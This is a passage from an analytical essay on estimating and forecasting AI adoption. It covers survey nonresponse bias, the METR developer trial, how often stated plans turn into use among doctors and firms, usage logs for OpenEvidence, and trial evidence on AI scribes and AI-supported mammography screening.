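A survey's answers are not enough to estimate *k* or *ρ*, because people who don't respond leave no answers to compare, but other information, such as the response rate, can limit their possible values. If a fraction *r* of the people invited answer, and a share *s* of those use AI, the true share among everyone invited lies between *r* × *s* and *r* × *s* + 1 − *r*. The range of 57% to 78% for all participants in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey comes from the same calculation, and it is fairly narrow because most of them answered the question about use. But if only one person in seventy answers, as in the bar association's older survey, a reported 72% is compatible with a true share anywhere from 1% to almost 100%. The American Medical Association drew its 2024 sample from its own file of US doctors, a good starting list, but gave no response rate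 with the results.

Organisers can also compare people who came through different channels. JetBrains, which sells programming software, knows that its customers may be more willing than others to fill in its questionnaire. For its *Developer Ecosystem Survey 2025* (2025), it advertised on social networks and elsewhere, then adjusted the answers from its own channels to match those of people who came from the outside sources. It then multiplied its customers' share of responses by 0.9 to allow for any remaining bias. If half of the respondents were customers, this would lower their share to 45%, equivalent to a *k* of about 1.2. The 10% cut looks like a judgement, but JetBrains published it, so readers can substitute their own figure. Stack Overflow could do something similar if it recruited more than a few percent of its respondents from elsewhere.

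The most reliable method is to include a question whose answer is known from records. Since June 2021, the AP–NORC polling panel has weighted its COVID-19 surveys so that the vaccinated share matches the CDC's count. Researchers surveying lawyers could likewise ask about a tool whose supplier counts its users, calculate *k* for that tool, and apply it to the other answers. This assumes that the tool's users are as likely to respond as users of other tools, which is doubtful if, say, a firm bought that tool and its lawyers chose the others themselves.

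When no such check is available, we can try values of *k* from about 1.2 to 2.1, based on the American vaccine surveys. These values correct the doctors' 72% to between 55% and 68%, before any allowance for hidden use. The value of *k* could be higher for AI surveys, because an invitation that mentions AI may attract AI users more strongly than a general health survey attracted vaccinated people. Even so, this range is a better starting point than the margin of error from random sampling, which would be about 2 points.

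### When the keenest users stay away

Selection can also hide the benefits of AI. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had this problem when it repeated a randomised trial with software developers. The first trial, in early 2025, found that AI made experienced developers slower. The second began in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers submitted each task from their own open-source projects before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it, then recorded how long the task took. The data cover more than 800 tasks.

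Tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound on the speed-up, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study.

More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusing easier. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 by hand. The trial therefore underrepresented the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI.

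Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without it. If they abandoned the slowest of these tasks, the measured average time without AI was too short and the estimated benefit of AI too small. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task took, which makes the times less reliable but doesn't clearly bias them for or against AI.

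How much larger the true effect is depends on the tasks developers held back. They did so because they expected AI to help a great deal, but METR's earlier trial had shown such expectations to be unreliable. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used the published data to test whether developers' predictions matched the time AI saved. Overall, AI saved about 6% of the time. It saved 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The predictions were therefore somewhat informative, which supports METR's reading, but the difference is modest.

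TFD also roughly corrects for selection by assuming that half of the sample was missing and resembled the cases with the largest gains. This gives a saving of about 20%. Its assumptions are meant to lean high, and they probably do, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who held back some tasks, not the share of tasks they held back, and METR thinks selection affected only a minority of both developers and tasks. A true saving between 6% and 20% fits this evidence, although a few very large gains among the missing tasks could push it higher.

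METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer developers refuse. It could also set the tasks itself, which would stop developers from holding any back but test AI on work they hadn't chosen. Assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI would partly solve the problem of withheld tasks but make recruitment harder, since the keenest users would risk having to give up AI altogether.

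## Turning stated plans into expected use

Even a survey of every doctor would give a poor forecast if its readers assumed that everyone would carry out their stated plans. In November 2024, the American Medical Association asked doctors about AI for documenting visits, and 55% said they already used it or would start within a year. Fourteen months later, 28% of doctors used it. Stated plans can still help a forecaster who knows what share of them people usually carry out.

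### How often people do what they plan

Health psychologists have often compared plans with later behaviour. Prestwich et al. (2015) cite a review of studies on exercise, condom use and cancer screening, in which a median of 47% of people who intended to act failed to do so. Among people with no such intention, a median of 7% acted anyway. At those rates, a survey of plans would overestimate how many people act if more than about 13% planned to. Below that, it would underestimate the number, because unplanned starts would outnumber abandoned plans.

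*The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behaviour across 422 studies, which means intentions account for about 28% of the variation in behaviour. In experiments, a medium-to-large change in people's intentions produced only a small-to-medium change in what they did, so a sales campaign that persuades many lawyers to plan on using AI should raise actual use by less than planned use. Sheeran and Webb also found that people are most likely to carry out plans that stay the same over time, but a survey that questions each person once can't identify those plans.

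Some of the shortfall would appear even if everyone judged their own future perfectly. The economist Charles Manski worked through that best case. In Manski (1989), *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, each respondent knows the true probability that they will act and answers yes if it is above one half. The people who say yes then have probabilities between 50% and 100%, and the people who say no have probabilities between 0% and 50%. If a share *P* says yes, the share who act must lie between

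*P*/2 and 1/2 + *P*/2

If 55% of people say they will act, the share who do could be anywhere from about 28% to 78%. In Manski's simplest example, everyone has a 51% chance of acting, so everyone says yes but only 51% act, even though nobody made a mistake.

Manski then checked whether real people met that standard. Of the young American men who said in autumn 1973 that they expected to be working a year later, 80% were. Of those who expected to be taking vocational courses, only 16% were, though good judgement would guarantee at least half. Women in a 1970 fertility survey were better at predicting whether they would have another child than when. Among those who intended to have more children, 66% had one within five years. But of those who intended to have the next one within two years, only 41% did, compared with 29% of those who expected to wait longer but had one in that time. Most survey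 questions about AI plans ask about timing, which people predict badly.

Manski's remedy was to ask people for the percentage chance that they will act. If 100 lawyers each put their chance of using an AI tool next year at 30%, a yes-or-no question would record no planned users, while the average of their answers would predict 30 users. *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting* (Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz, 2002) also recommends asking for probabilities, and concludes that yes-or-no answers need a conversion scale before they can be used in a forecast. The American Medical Association offers respondents time brackets, such as "within the next year", so their answers need converting too.

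Morwitz (2012), in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior*, reviewed 60 years of market research on purchase plans and found that they predict sales, but imperfectly. Some plans fail because the buyer's circumstances change, and others because the product arrives late or disappoints. In three field studies, Alexander (2008) found that people followed through less often on plans to buy really new products than on plans to buy improved versions of familiar ones, and the difference grew with time. For any given task, most doctors in 2024 had never used AI, which suggests a low rate of conversion from plans to use.

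Stated plans are still useful after discounting. *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* (Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar, 2000) found that, for products already on the market, purchase plans gave better forecasts than extending the past sales trend, contradicting an earlier study. Averaging the forecasts from the different methods was more accurate still, with errors about a third lower than those from the trend alone.

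### Testing doctors' plans against later use

The American Medical Association's surveys allow a similar test for AI. Each time, the association asked doctors which uses they currently incorporated into their practice and when they expected to start the others. The two questions match well, and plans predict behaviour best when both questions refer to the same action, context and time, according to the National Cancer Institute.

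The share using or planning to use a tool includes people who already use it, so those have to come out first. The conversion rate is then

(later use − earlier use) / (using or planning − earlier use)

For visit documentation, 55% of respondents were using AI or planning to, and 21% were already using it, leaving 34% who planned to start. Use rose by 7 points, so the conversion rate is 7/34, or 0.21. The table shows the same calculation for the seven uses with published figures from early 2026. Its last column uses a narrower base, explained below.

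| Use of AI | Using or planning within a year, Nov 2024 | Using, Nov 2024 | Using, early 2026 | Conversion rate, base of all doctors | Conversion rate, base of doctors who found the use relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research summaries | 55% | 13% | 39% | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| Chart summaries | 52% | 12% | 28% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 56% | 20% | 30% | 0.28 | 0.49 |
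| Draft replies to patients | 55% | 9% | 19% | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Visit documentation | 55% | 21% | 28% | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Assistive diagnosis | 51% | 12% | 17% | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Translation | 57% | 14% | 18% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| All seven together | | | | 0.28 | 0.51 |

As a share of all doctors, use rose by a little over a quarter of what doctors had planned, but this ratio ranged from under 0.1 for translation to over 0.6 for research summaries. The plans did not predict this variation, since they all fell between 51% and 57%. Doctors can often look up research with a general chatbot without their employer buying anything. Most other uses need a purchase, and 65% of doctors had no direct influence on their practice's technology decisions in 2024, up from 52% in 2023.

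These rates are approximations, because the association did not follow the same doctors from one survey to the next. A true conversion rate counts only planners who started, while the rise in use also includes doctors who started without a plan. If 7% of non-planners started, as in the health studies, the overall rate would fall from 0.28 to about 0.20. Accounting for doctors who gave up a tool would raise it. Both plans and use were also self-reported.

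### Which doctors answered the question about plans

The table's more serious flaw is that its figures for plans and later use may cover different groups of doctors. In 2026 the association put the question about timing only to doctors who had rated the use 3, 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of relevance to their practice. If it did the same in 2024, the 55% planning or using AI for visit documentation was a share of those doctors, while the 28% using it later was a share of all doctors. Dividing 28% by 55% would then make doctors look less likely to follow through on their plans than they were.

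The 2024 report mentions no such filter, but one almost certainly applied in both 2023 and 2024. The report gives 46% as the share already using AI for surgical simulation and guidance or planning to within a year, but only 31% of doctors considered that use relevant to their practice, and 13% were enthusiastic about it. If the association had asked every doctor about their use and plans, at least 15% would have been using or planning to adopt a tool they thought irrelevant to their work. In 2023, the share using it or planning to was 39%, and 31% considered it relevant.

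Multiplying the plans by the share of doctors who found each use relevant gives a rough correction. For visit documentation, 55% of the 80% who found it relevant is 44% of all doctors. Subtracting the 21% who already used it leaves 23 points of new plans, so the 7-point rise in use gives a conversion rate of 0.30. The last column of the table applies this correction throughout, which nearly doubles the overall rate to 0.51.

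That probably overcorrects. The published relevance figures seem to count only ratings of 4 or 5, as the report does for its other five-point scales, while the 2026 filter also included doctors who chose 3. The true rates should therefore lie between the two columns, from a quarter to a half overall. At the upper end, doctors would follow through on their plans about as often as the people in the health studies.

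For research summaries, the correction reverses the result. About 36% of all doctors were using them or planning to within a year, and 39% were using them by early 2026, so stated plans underestimated use. Under Manski's best case, at least half of those who plan to start should do so. On the narrower base, research summaries and chart summaries pass that test, discharge instructions just miss it, and the other four fail. But Manski's reasoning assumes that no single event changes many people's plans at once, and a popular product or a round of hospital budget cuts could do that.

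### Using one round's rate to forecast the next

A conversion rate helps a forecaster only if it carries over to the next round of plans. The association's 2023 survey lets us check this for six of the seven uses, as the association published no 2023 figure for using AI to draft replies. The rates below use all doctors as the base.

| Use of AI | Using or planning within a year, Aug 2023 | Using, Aug 2023 | Using, Nov 2024 | Conversion rate, 2023–24 | Conversion rate, 2024–26 |
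|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit documentation | 39% | 13% | 21% | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Research summaries | 37% | 6% | 13% | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 41% | 14% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Chart summaries | 38% | 8% | 12% | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Translation | 44% | 11% | 14% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Assistive diagnosis | 40% | 11% | 12% | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| All six together | | | | 0.16 | 0.29 |

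The overall conversion rate rose from 0.16 in the first period, which lasted 15 months, to 0.29 in the second, which lasted 14. Translation had a low rate in both periods, while the rates for both kinds of summary roughly tripled. Visit documentation was the only use whose rate fell, although doctors were most enthusiastic about it.

A forecaster who applied the first round's 0.16 to the new plans in November 2024 would have predicted 21% plus 0.16 of the remaining 34 points, or about 27%, for visit documentation. The actual figure was 28%. The next table compares this method with some alternatives across the six uses.

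| Forecast of use in early 2026, made in November 2024 | Average error |
|---|---|
| Every plan comes true | 28 points |
| Use stays where it was | 11 points |
| Use rises by as many points as it did in 2023–24 | 6.8 points |
| Plans convert at the 2023–24 rate | 6.4 points |
| Average of the last two | 6.1 points |

Discounting the plans removes more than three quarters of the error. The last three methods performed too similarly on six uses to be ranked, although their order matches what Armstrong and colleagues found for consumer products. All three predicted about 20% for research summaries and missed by 19 points. No discount calibrated on past data could have predicted that jump, and a forecaster should expect one use in every handful to depart from the pattern.

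The doubt about the filter matters much less for these forecasts. If the association applied the same filter in 2023 and 2024, the filter distorted the conversion rate and the new plans in the same way, so the distortions largely cancel. The narrower base gives nearly the same forecasts, with an average error of 5.9 points. The raw rates are therefore safe to apply to the next round of plans, provided the question stays the same, but they are not evidence of how often doctors carry out their plans.

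In early 2026, 61% of the doctors who found visit documentation relevant were using AI for it or expected to by the end of the year, according to the American Medical Association. If the 33% who planned to start do so at the two past rates for that use, 0.21 and 0.31, the share using it would rise from 28% to between 35% and 38% by about spring 2027. For research summaries, 70% were using AI or planning to, and the same method gives 46% to 58%. That range is wider because the two past rates were further apart.

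### Whether enthusiasm ranked the uses correctly

The 2024 survey also recorded which uses doctors were enthusiastic about, so enthusiasm can be tested the same way. The rank correlation between enthusiasm for the seven uses in 2024 and their use in 2026 is about 0.7, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between enthusiasm and growth in use over that period is only about 0.3. Visit documentation drew the most enthusiasm, from 59% of doctors, but its use grew by 7 percentage points. Research summaries ranked fourth at 43%, and their use grew by 26 points.

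Enthusiasm ranked the level of use better than raw plans did. The order of the uses by enthusiasm in 2024 had a correlation of about 0.4 with their order by level of use in 2026, compared with about 0.2 for raw plans. *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (Juster, 1966) reported the reverse for household purchases, where buying plans were strongly related to later buying and attitudes much less so, in some studies hardly at all. The filter on the timing question may explain part of the difference. It left out the doctors most likely to say no, which narrowed the plans for all seven uses to a range of six points, so small differences decided their order. Correcting the plans for relevance raises their correlation with later use to about 0.4.

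With only seven uses to compare, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, and this one is 0.7. The seven are also probably the most popular uses of 2026, which would make enthusiasm look like a better predictor of use than it was, because the use it predicted worst is left out. In 2024, 46% of doctors were enthusiastic about automating insurance pre-authorisation, the paperwork for getting an insurer's approval before treatment. That is more than were enthusiastic about research summaries, but the published 2026 figures don't include pre-authorisation. If fewer doctors used it than any of the seven, as seems likely, including it would lower the correlation to about 0.5.

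### Firms' expected and actual use

American firms have predicted their own AI use more accurately than doctors have. The Census Bureau's business survey also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. The table compares four of those expectations with the share of firms that reported using AI six months later.

| When firms answered | Share expecting to use AI within six months | Share using AI about six months later |
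|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 6.6% | About 5.7% |
| Start of 2025 | About 9% | About 9% |
| Late 2025 | Over 20% | Just over 21% |
| Spring 2026 | At most 23% | 24.6% |

The first expectation comes from *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, a 2024 paper on the Census data, and the matching outcome is calculated from growth figures that Allen reports. Allen also found that firms had met their early-2025 expectations by the end of June. The late-2025 figures are from TechInformed, a technology news site. For spring 2026, the expectation is the top of the range published by the U.S. Census Bureau, and the outcome is from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Bureau's data up to early October by the consultancy Kent Applied. The Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so the two halves of the table are on different scales, but the expectation and outcome within each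 row are on the same scale.

Firms at first overestimated how much they would use AI, and recently they have slightly underestimated it. Highfill and Samuels's *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares expected and actual adoption from 2023 to 2026 and finds the same course with a stage in between. Adoption was slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, then close to expectations. These findings fit the idea that firms are learning to predict their own use, but Highfill and Samuels want a longer series before calling it a trend.

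Firms' predictions came within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' summary *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. In early 2024, 5.4% of firms used AI and 6.6% expected to, but use rose by only about 0.3 points. Assuming that each firm's use would stay the same would therefore also have come within 2 points, and it would have been more accurate than the firms' expectations. The expectations became more useful than that assumption in late 2025, when use rose from 18% to 21%.

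Accuracy also varied widely between industries. TechInformed reports that in late 2025, professional services and finance both underestimated how much their AI use would grow by spring 2026. Professional services include law firms, so lawyers' plans may not need as large a discount as doctors'.

Firms had an easier question to answer than doctors did, because they were asked about the next six months rather than the next year, and a person answering for a business is more likely to have a say in what it buys. One enthusiastic employee can also be enough to fulfil a firm's plan.

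The expected total can be correct even if many individual plans are not. Around the end of 2025, 18% of firms used AI and 22% expected to within six months, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. So 4% planned to start, and 78% neither used AI nor planned to. If only half of the planners had started, use would still have reached 22% as long as one in forty of the other firms had started too. Firms' conversion rate could therefore be as low as doctors' even though the total was correct. The Census Bureau could measure this rate, because it surveys each firm in its sample every 12 weeks for a year and could compare a firm's plan with its answer 24 weeks later.

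Changes in firms' plans have also been an early sign of changes in use. EIG, a US think tank, noticed that the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its old trend. Use began to rise faster at the start of 2025, about six months later, which matches the period the survey question covers.

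## Medicine: enthusiasm, use and results

Doctors' hopes for AI have risen since 2023, when 65% thought AI tools gave them an advantage in caring for patients. The share reached 69% in 2024 and 76% in 2026, according to the American Medical Association. In 2026, 78% expected AI to help with efficiency at work, 74% with diagnosis and 64% with cognitive overload, as Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* (2026) reported. The figure for cognitive overload had been 48% in 2024.

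In 2023, only 38% of doctors used AI for anything on the association's list, so at least 27% saw an advantage in tools they weren't using in their practice. By 2026, the share who saw an advantage and the share who used AI were almost equal, at 76% and 72%.

The finding that around 70% of doctors hoped for relief from burnout rests on a loosely worded question, which asked how AI "could" affect their wellbeing and allowed several answers. Of those who replied, 73% chose automating administrative work and 70% chose handing over some clinical tasks. A doctor who thought relief was possible but unlikely could have chosen both.

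### Use in claims and logs

Early insurance claims showed very low use of AI in American medicine. Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion claims from 2018 to mid-2023 for *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023). Only two kinds of AI device, one for coronary artery disease and one for diabetic eye disease, had more than 10,000 claims. In the association's August 2023 survey, 38% of doctors said they used AI.

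The two results barely conflict because they cover different things. *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech* counted only 16 billing codes for AI procedures. The newer *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* searched private insurers' claims for 11 AI services, all of which analyse scans, images or other recordings of the body. None writes notes or summarises research, so the claims don't cover the tools behind most of the growth reported in the surveys.

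Usage logs are more useful for measuring how clinicians use AI to summarize research. OpenEvidence, an online service that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature, grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026), an account of a paper in the medical journal JAMA. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that 952,008 verified American clinicians, including 556,200 doctors, asked about 271 million questions in that period. About 90% of monthly users returned the following month, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary.

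The association's finding that 39% of doctors used AI research summaries in early 2026 can be checked against these logs. The United States has about a million doctors, so more than half had tried OpenEvidence by June. If doctors made up the same share of monthly users as of all users, about 410,000 of them, or 41%, used it that month. Other products would add to that total, so the survey's 39% looks about right or slightly low, although usage was still growing between the survey and June. Correcting the 39% for keen users being 1.2 to 2.1 times as likely to answer would have lowered it to between 23% and 35%, probably making it less accurate. One possible reason is that the survey missed some doctors who look things up with AI but don't think of it as something they "incorporate" into their practice.

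*More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) repeats OpenEvidence's estimate that 40% of US doctors use the service daily. The same logs make this implausible, because it would mean about 400,000 daily users, or 72% of all the doctors who had asked it a question by June. The log evidence is not fully independent, since three of the JAMA paper's authors work for OpenEvidence and the journal's publisher licenses content to the company.

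### How often doctors use a scribe they have been given

Hospital records show which clinicians have access to ambient scribes and how often they use them. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) pooled data on 8,581 clinicians at five academic medical centres between 2023 and 2025. Of these clinicians, 21% had been given a scribe. The share ranged from 7% at Mass General Brigham, which supplied most of the sample, to 64% at Yale New Haven. Each centre set its own eligibility rules, so much of that spread reflects employers' decisions rather than doctors' enthusiasm.

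Of the 1,809 clinicians with access, 577 used the scribe for at least half of their notes, 780 used it for fewer, and data were missing for the other 452. So between 7% and 12% of all clinicians in the study used a scribe for at least half of their notes. A survey that counted anyone who used a scribe at all could report roughly two or three times as many.

Use also differs widely between settings:

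- At the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), researchers gave scribes to doctors at random in a trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). The doctors used them in 30% to 34% of visits, depending on the product.
- At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), the 310 doctors who signed up in the first two months used one in 59% of visits, according to *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026). They were 19% of those eligible.
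- At the University of Wisconsin, median use was 71% in a trial that admitted only clinicians willing to use the software, according to Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*. After a wider rollout to 556 clinicians, scribes wrote 64% of the notes they could have written.
- In a Stanford emergency department, studied by Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, doctors used one in 11% of eligible visits. The top tenth of users accounted for 70.5% of these, according to the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*.

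Volunteers use scribes about twice as much as the UCLA doctors did, though the UCLA trial was also short and early (November 2024 to January 2025). Of these results, the Wisconsin rollout best supports a forecast of heavy use, because use fell only slightly when the group grew from 66 people to more than 500. Even there, the group wrote about a third of suitable notes without a scribe.

### Why research summaries grew fastest

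Doctors' use of AI research summaries tripled between late 2024 and early 2026. It grew much faster than their use of AI for documentation, although they had been more enthusiastic about documentation. This is probably because research summaries are free and don't need an employer's approval.

OpenEvidence is free to clinicians, and it spread among individuals before hospitals adopted it. The company did not offer free deployment across whole hospital systems until December 2026, according to *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026). Young doctors, who seldom control a budget, use it most. Doctors within ten years of graduating had a share of its users 2.5 times their share of the workforce, according to Nonalgorithmic. Anupam Jena, a co-author of the JAMA paper, contrasts this rapid spread with that of electronic health records, which was slow until the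 government regulated them.

Doctors also already used online reference works, which the new tool could replace. *Public Interest in an AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Patel, Liu and Jena, 2025) compared estimated web traffic to OpenEvidence and to UpToDate, an older reference work written by experts. Between January 2021 and June 2025, monthly American visits to UpToDate fell from 5.63 million to 2.67 million, while visits to OpenEvidence rose from none to 1.59 million. In Canada, where OpenEvidence wasn't available, searches for it stayed flat.

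The Canadian comparison makes it unlikely that the American rise was just general curiosity about AI, but it is a weaker test than it looks, because people rarely search for a product they can't use. It also can't separate the effect of price from the effect of quality. UpToDate lost nearly twice as many visits as OpenEvidence gained, and searches for UpToDate began to fall in early 2023, more than a year before OpenEvidence began growing quickly. Some doctors were probably moving to other tools as well.

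Free scribes provide a better test of whether price limits adoption. OpenEvidence began giving one away in August 2025, according to Sacra's *OpenEvidence vs Doximity*. Five months later, the association's survey showed that doctors' use of AI for documentation had risen only seven points since late 2024. Five months isn't long, but offering a free scribe wasn't enough to produce a jump like the one in research summaries. Similarly, doctors' use of AI for translation rose by only four points, although free translation software has existed for years.

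Patient data probably explains the difference. A doctor using a scribe must record the patient and then get the note into the hospital's record system, but she can ask which antibiotic suits a kidney patient without recording or naming anyone. In the association's 2026 survey, 71% of doctors were concerned about patient privacy when using AI tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools their institution provided.

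Employers can also spread a tool quickly. Chart summaries, which need access to patients' records, had the second-largest increase in use. So the original explanation holds in a narrower form. A tool spreads fastest when doctors can use it on their own without patient data, and it helps if the tool is free. The evidence for this is limited to seven uses and one very successful product, OpenEvidence, which may have been better than what doctors had before.

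### Minutes saved by scribes

Randomised trials of AI scribes began to appear in late 2025. The UCLA trial assigned 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or a control group that worked as usual. Doctors given Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group (confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The difference with DAX was 1.7%, which was not statistically significant.

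Those averages cover all of a doctor's notes, including the majority written without the scribe. If the whole saving came from the 29.5% of visits in which doctors used Nabla, notes for those visits took about a third less time. The same calculation for DAX gives about 5%. The time saved per visit and the share of visits using a scribe are separate quantities to forecast, and either could rise as the products improve.

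The Wisconsin trial randomly assigned 66 clinicians to start using a scribe in one of three waves over 24 weeks, with those still waiting serving as the comparison group. Documentation time fell by 0.36 hours, or about 22 minutes, per day. Afshar and Baumann found that converting the logs to a standard eight-hour day had produced a few extreme values, but dropping the top 0.5% of observations left the result almost unchanged, at 0.34 hours.

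Rotenstein and colleagues used difference-in-differences rather than random assignment, comparing the change among clinicians who received a scribe with the change over the same months among colleagues who didn't. Those with scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care, and 27 fewer if they used the scribe in at least half of their visits. Part of that gap came from the comparison group, whose documentation time rose by about 7 minutes in the raw averages, while it fell by about 7 among clinicians with scribes. The raw figures understate the scribes' effect because they include some months before each clinician received one, but they may explain why a doctor with a scribe may not notice much difference from the year before.

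*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found from logs that frequent users in one medical group saved 13.6 minutes per day. This is close to the other results, so about 14 to 22 minutes a day is a reasonable estimate for clinicians who use a scribe regularly. However, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis of wider evidence, rated the certainty of the time savings as low, and its confidence interval ranged from a large saving to a moderate loss.

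The time an AI scribe saves also depends on what it replaces. In the Stanford emergency department, doctors using one spent 28% less time on documentation during their shifts, though they tended to use it for simpler cases. In another emergency department, doctors spent 4.3 minutes per adult patient on notes with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one.

### Evenings

Much of the appeal of AI scribes is that doctors could stop finishing notes at home, but the evidence for this benefit is weak. In the five-centre study, work outside scheduled hours fell by 3 minutes per eight patient hours. This fall wasn't statistically significant in the main analysis, though it was in some alternative versions. In the Wisconsin study, the fall was no longer significant when the researchers dropped the top 3% of observations.

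Study length may be part of the problem, because a short study could measure clinicians' work while they are still learning. I.M. Matters (2025) describes a study of 66 primary care clinicians whose after-hours work was 32% above its earlier level on day 10 of using a scribe and 42% below it by day 50. But these were the 36% of eligible clinicians who had volunteered, and they had more patients than their colleagues, so they probably had more to gain.

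### What doctors believe they saved

Users of AI scribes report much greater benefits in surveys than the logs show. At UCSF, 86.5% of the doctors surveyed said the scribe had reduced their documentation time, but their answers had no significant relationship to the change in their logged documentation time. A doctor whose documentation time hadn't changed had a 31% predicted chance of saying the scribe had cut it significantly, compared with 43% for a doctor who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour.

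Most doctors in the single medical group reported saving hours each week outside the clinic, while the logs of frequent users showed savings of little more than an hour a week in total. The two figures measure slightly different things, but doctors' own estimates of the time a scribe saves them are clearly a poor substitute for logs.

UCSF's doctors may have reported saving time because the work felt easier. With an AI scribe, they don't have to remember the conversation or type during it. The doctors who did save time were mostly those who had been slow at documentation before.

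### Burnout

AI scribes seem to improve doctors' wellbeing more than would be expected from the time they save. In Wisconsin, the burnout score fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, and the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, but this missed the stricter threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set because they were testing two main outcomes.

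In the UCLA trial, doctors' scores for stress and task load improved with both products, including DAX, which saved no measurable time. Task load fell by 40 points on a 400-point scale with DAX and by 32 with Nabla. The improvement may come from a benefit other than time, such as being able to look at the patient, or from doctors giving more positive answers because they knew they had a new tool, or both. Doctors always know whether they have a scribe, so these trials can't fully separate the two explanations.

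The Afshar and Baumann interviews support the first, since nearly all of the ten clinicians said they would be disappointed or would consider leaving if the software disappeared. In a third randomised trial, *Comparing ambient scribes* by Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), clinicians tried two products in turn. Burnout and time on notes both fell, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*.

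Studies without a control group report larger effects. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. Some of that drop could be due to novelty, or to clinicians signing up when their burnout was especially bad and then recovering. The single medical group, by contrast, found no significant change. In the meta-analysis, the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall included zero. A hospital that buys scribes has a good chance of reducing burnout, but no guarantee.

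### Visits and revenue

Clinicians with scribes saw 0.49 more patients a week (1.7%) than they otherwise would have, according to Rotenstein and colleagues. But weekly visits fell over the period, by about 1.5 among clinicians who got scribes and 1.8 among those who didn't. Heavy users gained one visit a week.

The researchers valued the change at $167 per clinician per month, or about $2,000 a year, by applying Medicare's national rates to the visits billed. This is an estimate of extra billing before the cost of the software, not of doctors' earnings.

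Replacing human scribes may save more. The University of Wisconsin's health system cut the number of clinicians using remote human scribes from 250 to 35, and its scribe costs fell by $4.4 million. If that is a yearly figure, the saving is about $20,000 for each clinician who stopped using one. Notes written with AI also matched the final billing codes better, scoring 6.9 out of 10 for compliance compared with 5.9 for notes written by people. That could affect what the hospital is paid.

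### Breast cancer screening

The strongest evidence that AI improves medical care is in diagnosis, but only 17% of doctors in the association's 2026 survey used AI to assist with it, the lowest of the seven published figures. Most doctors don't read scans, but a very large trial now supports the use of AI by those who do.

Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group without AI. In the other group, software first scored the risk, so that one radiologist could read most mammograms and two read only those with the highest scores. Interim results showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to the cancer news site ecancer.

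*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported the final results in January 2026. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. The remaining cancers, called interval cancers because they were found between screenings, were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant.

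If 100 interval cancers had appeared in the group without AI, a sensitivity of 73.8% would mean that screening found about 282 others. The AI group would then have had 88 interval cancers and about 363 found at screening. AI-supported screening would therefore have found 81 more cancers, or 29% more, but only 12 fewer would have appeared between screenings. Without AI, many of the other 69 might have been found at the next screening, when they could have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm. Finding out whether AI-supported screening saves lives will take longer follow-up.

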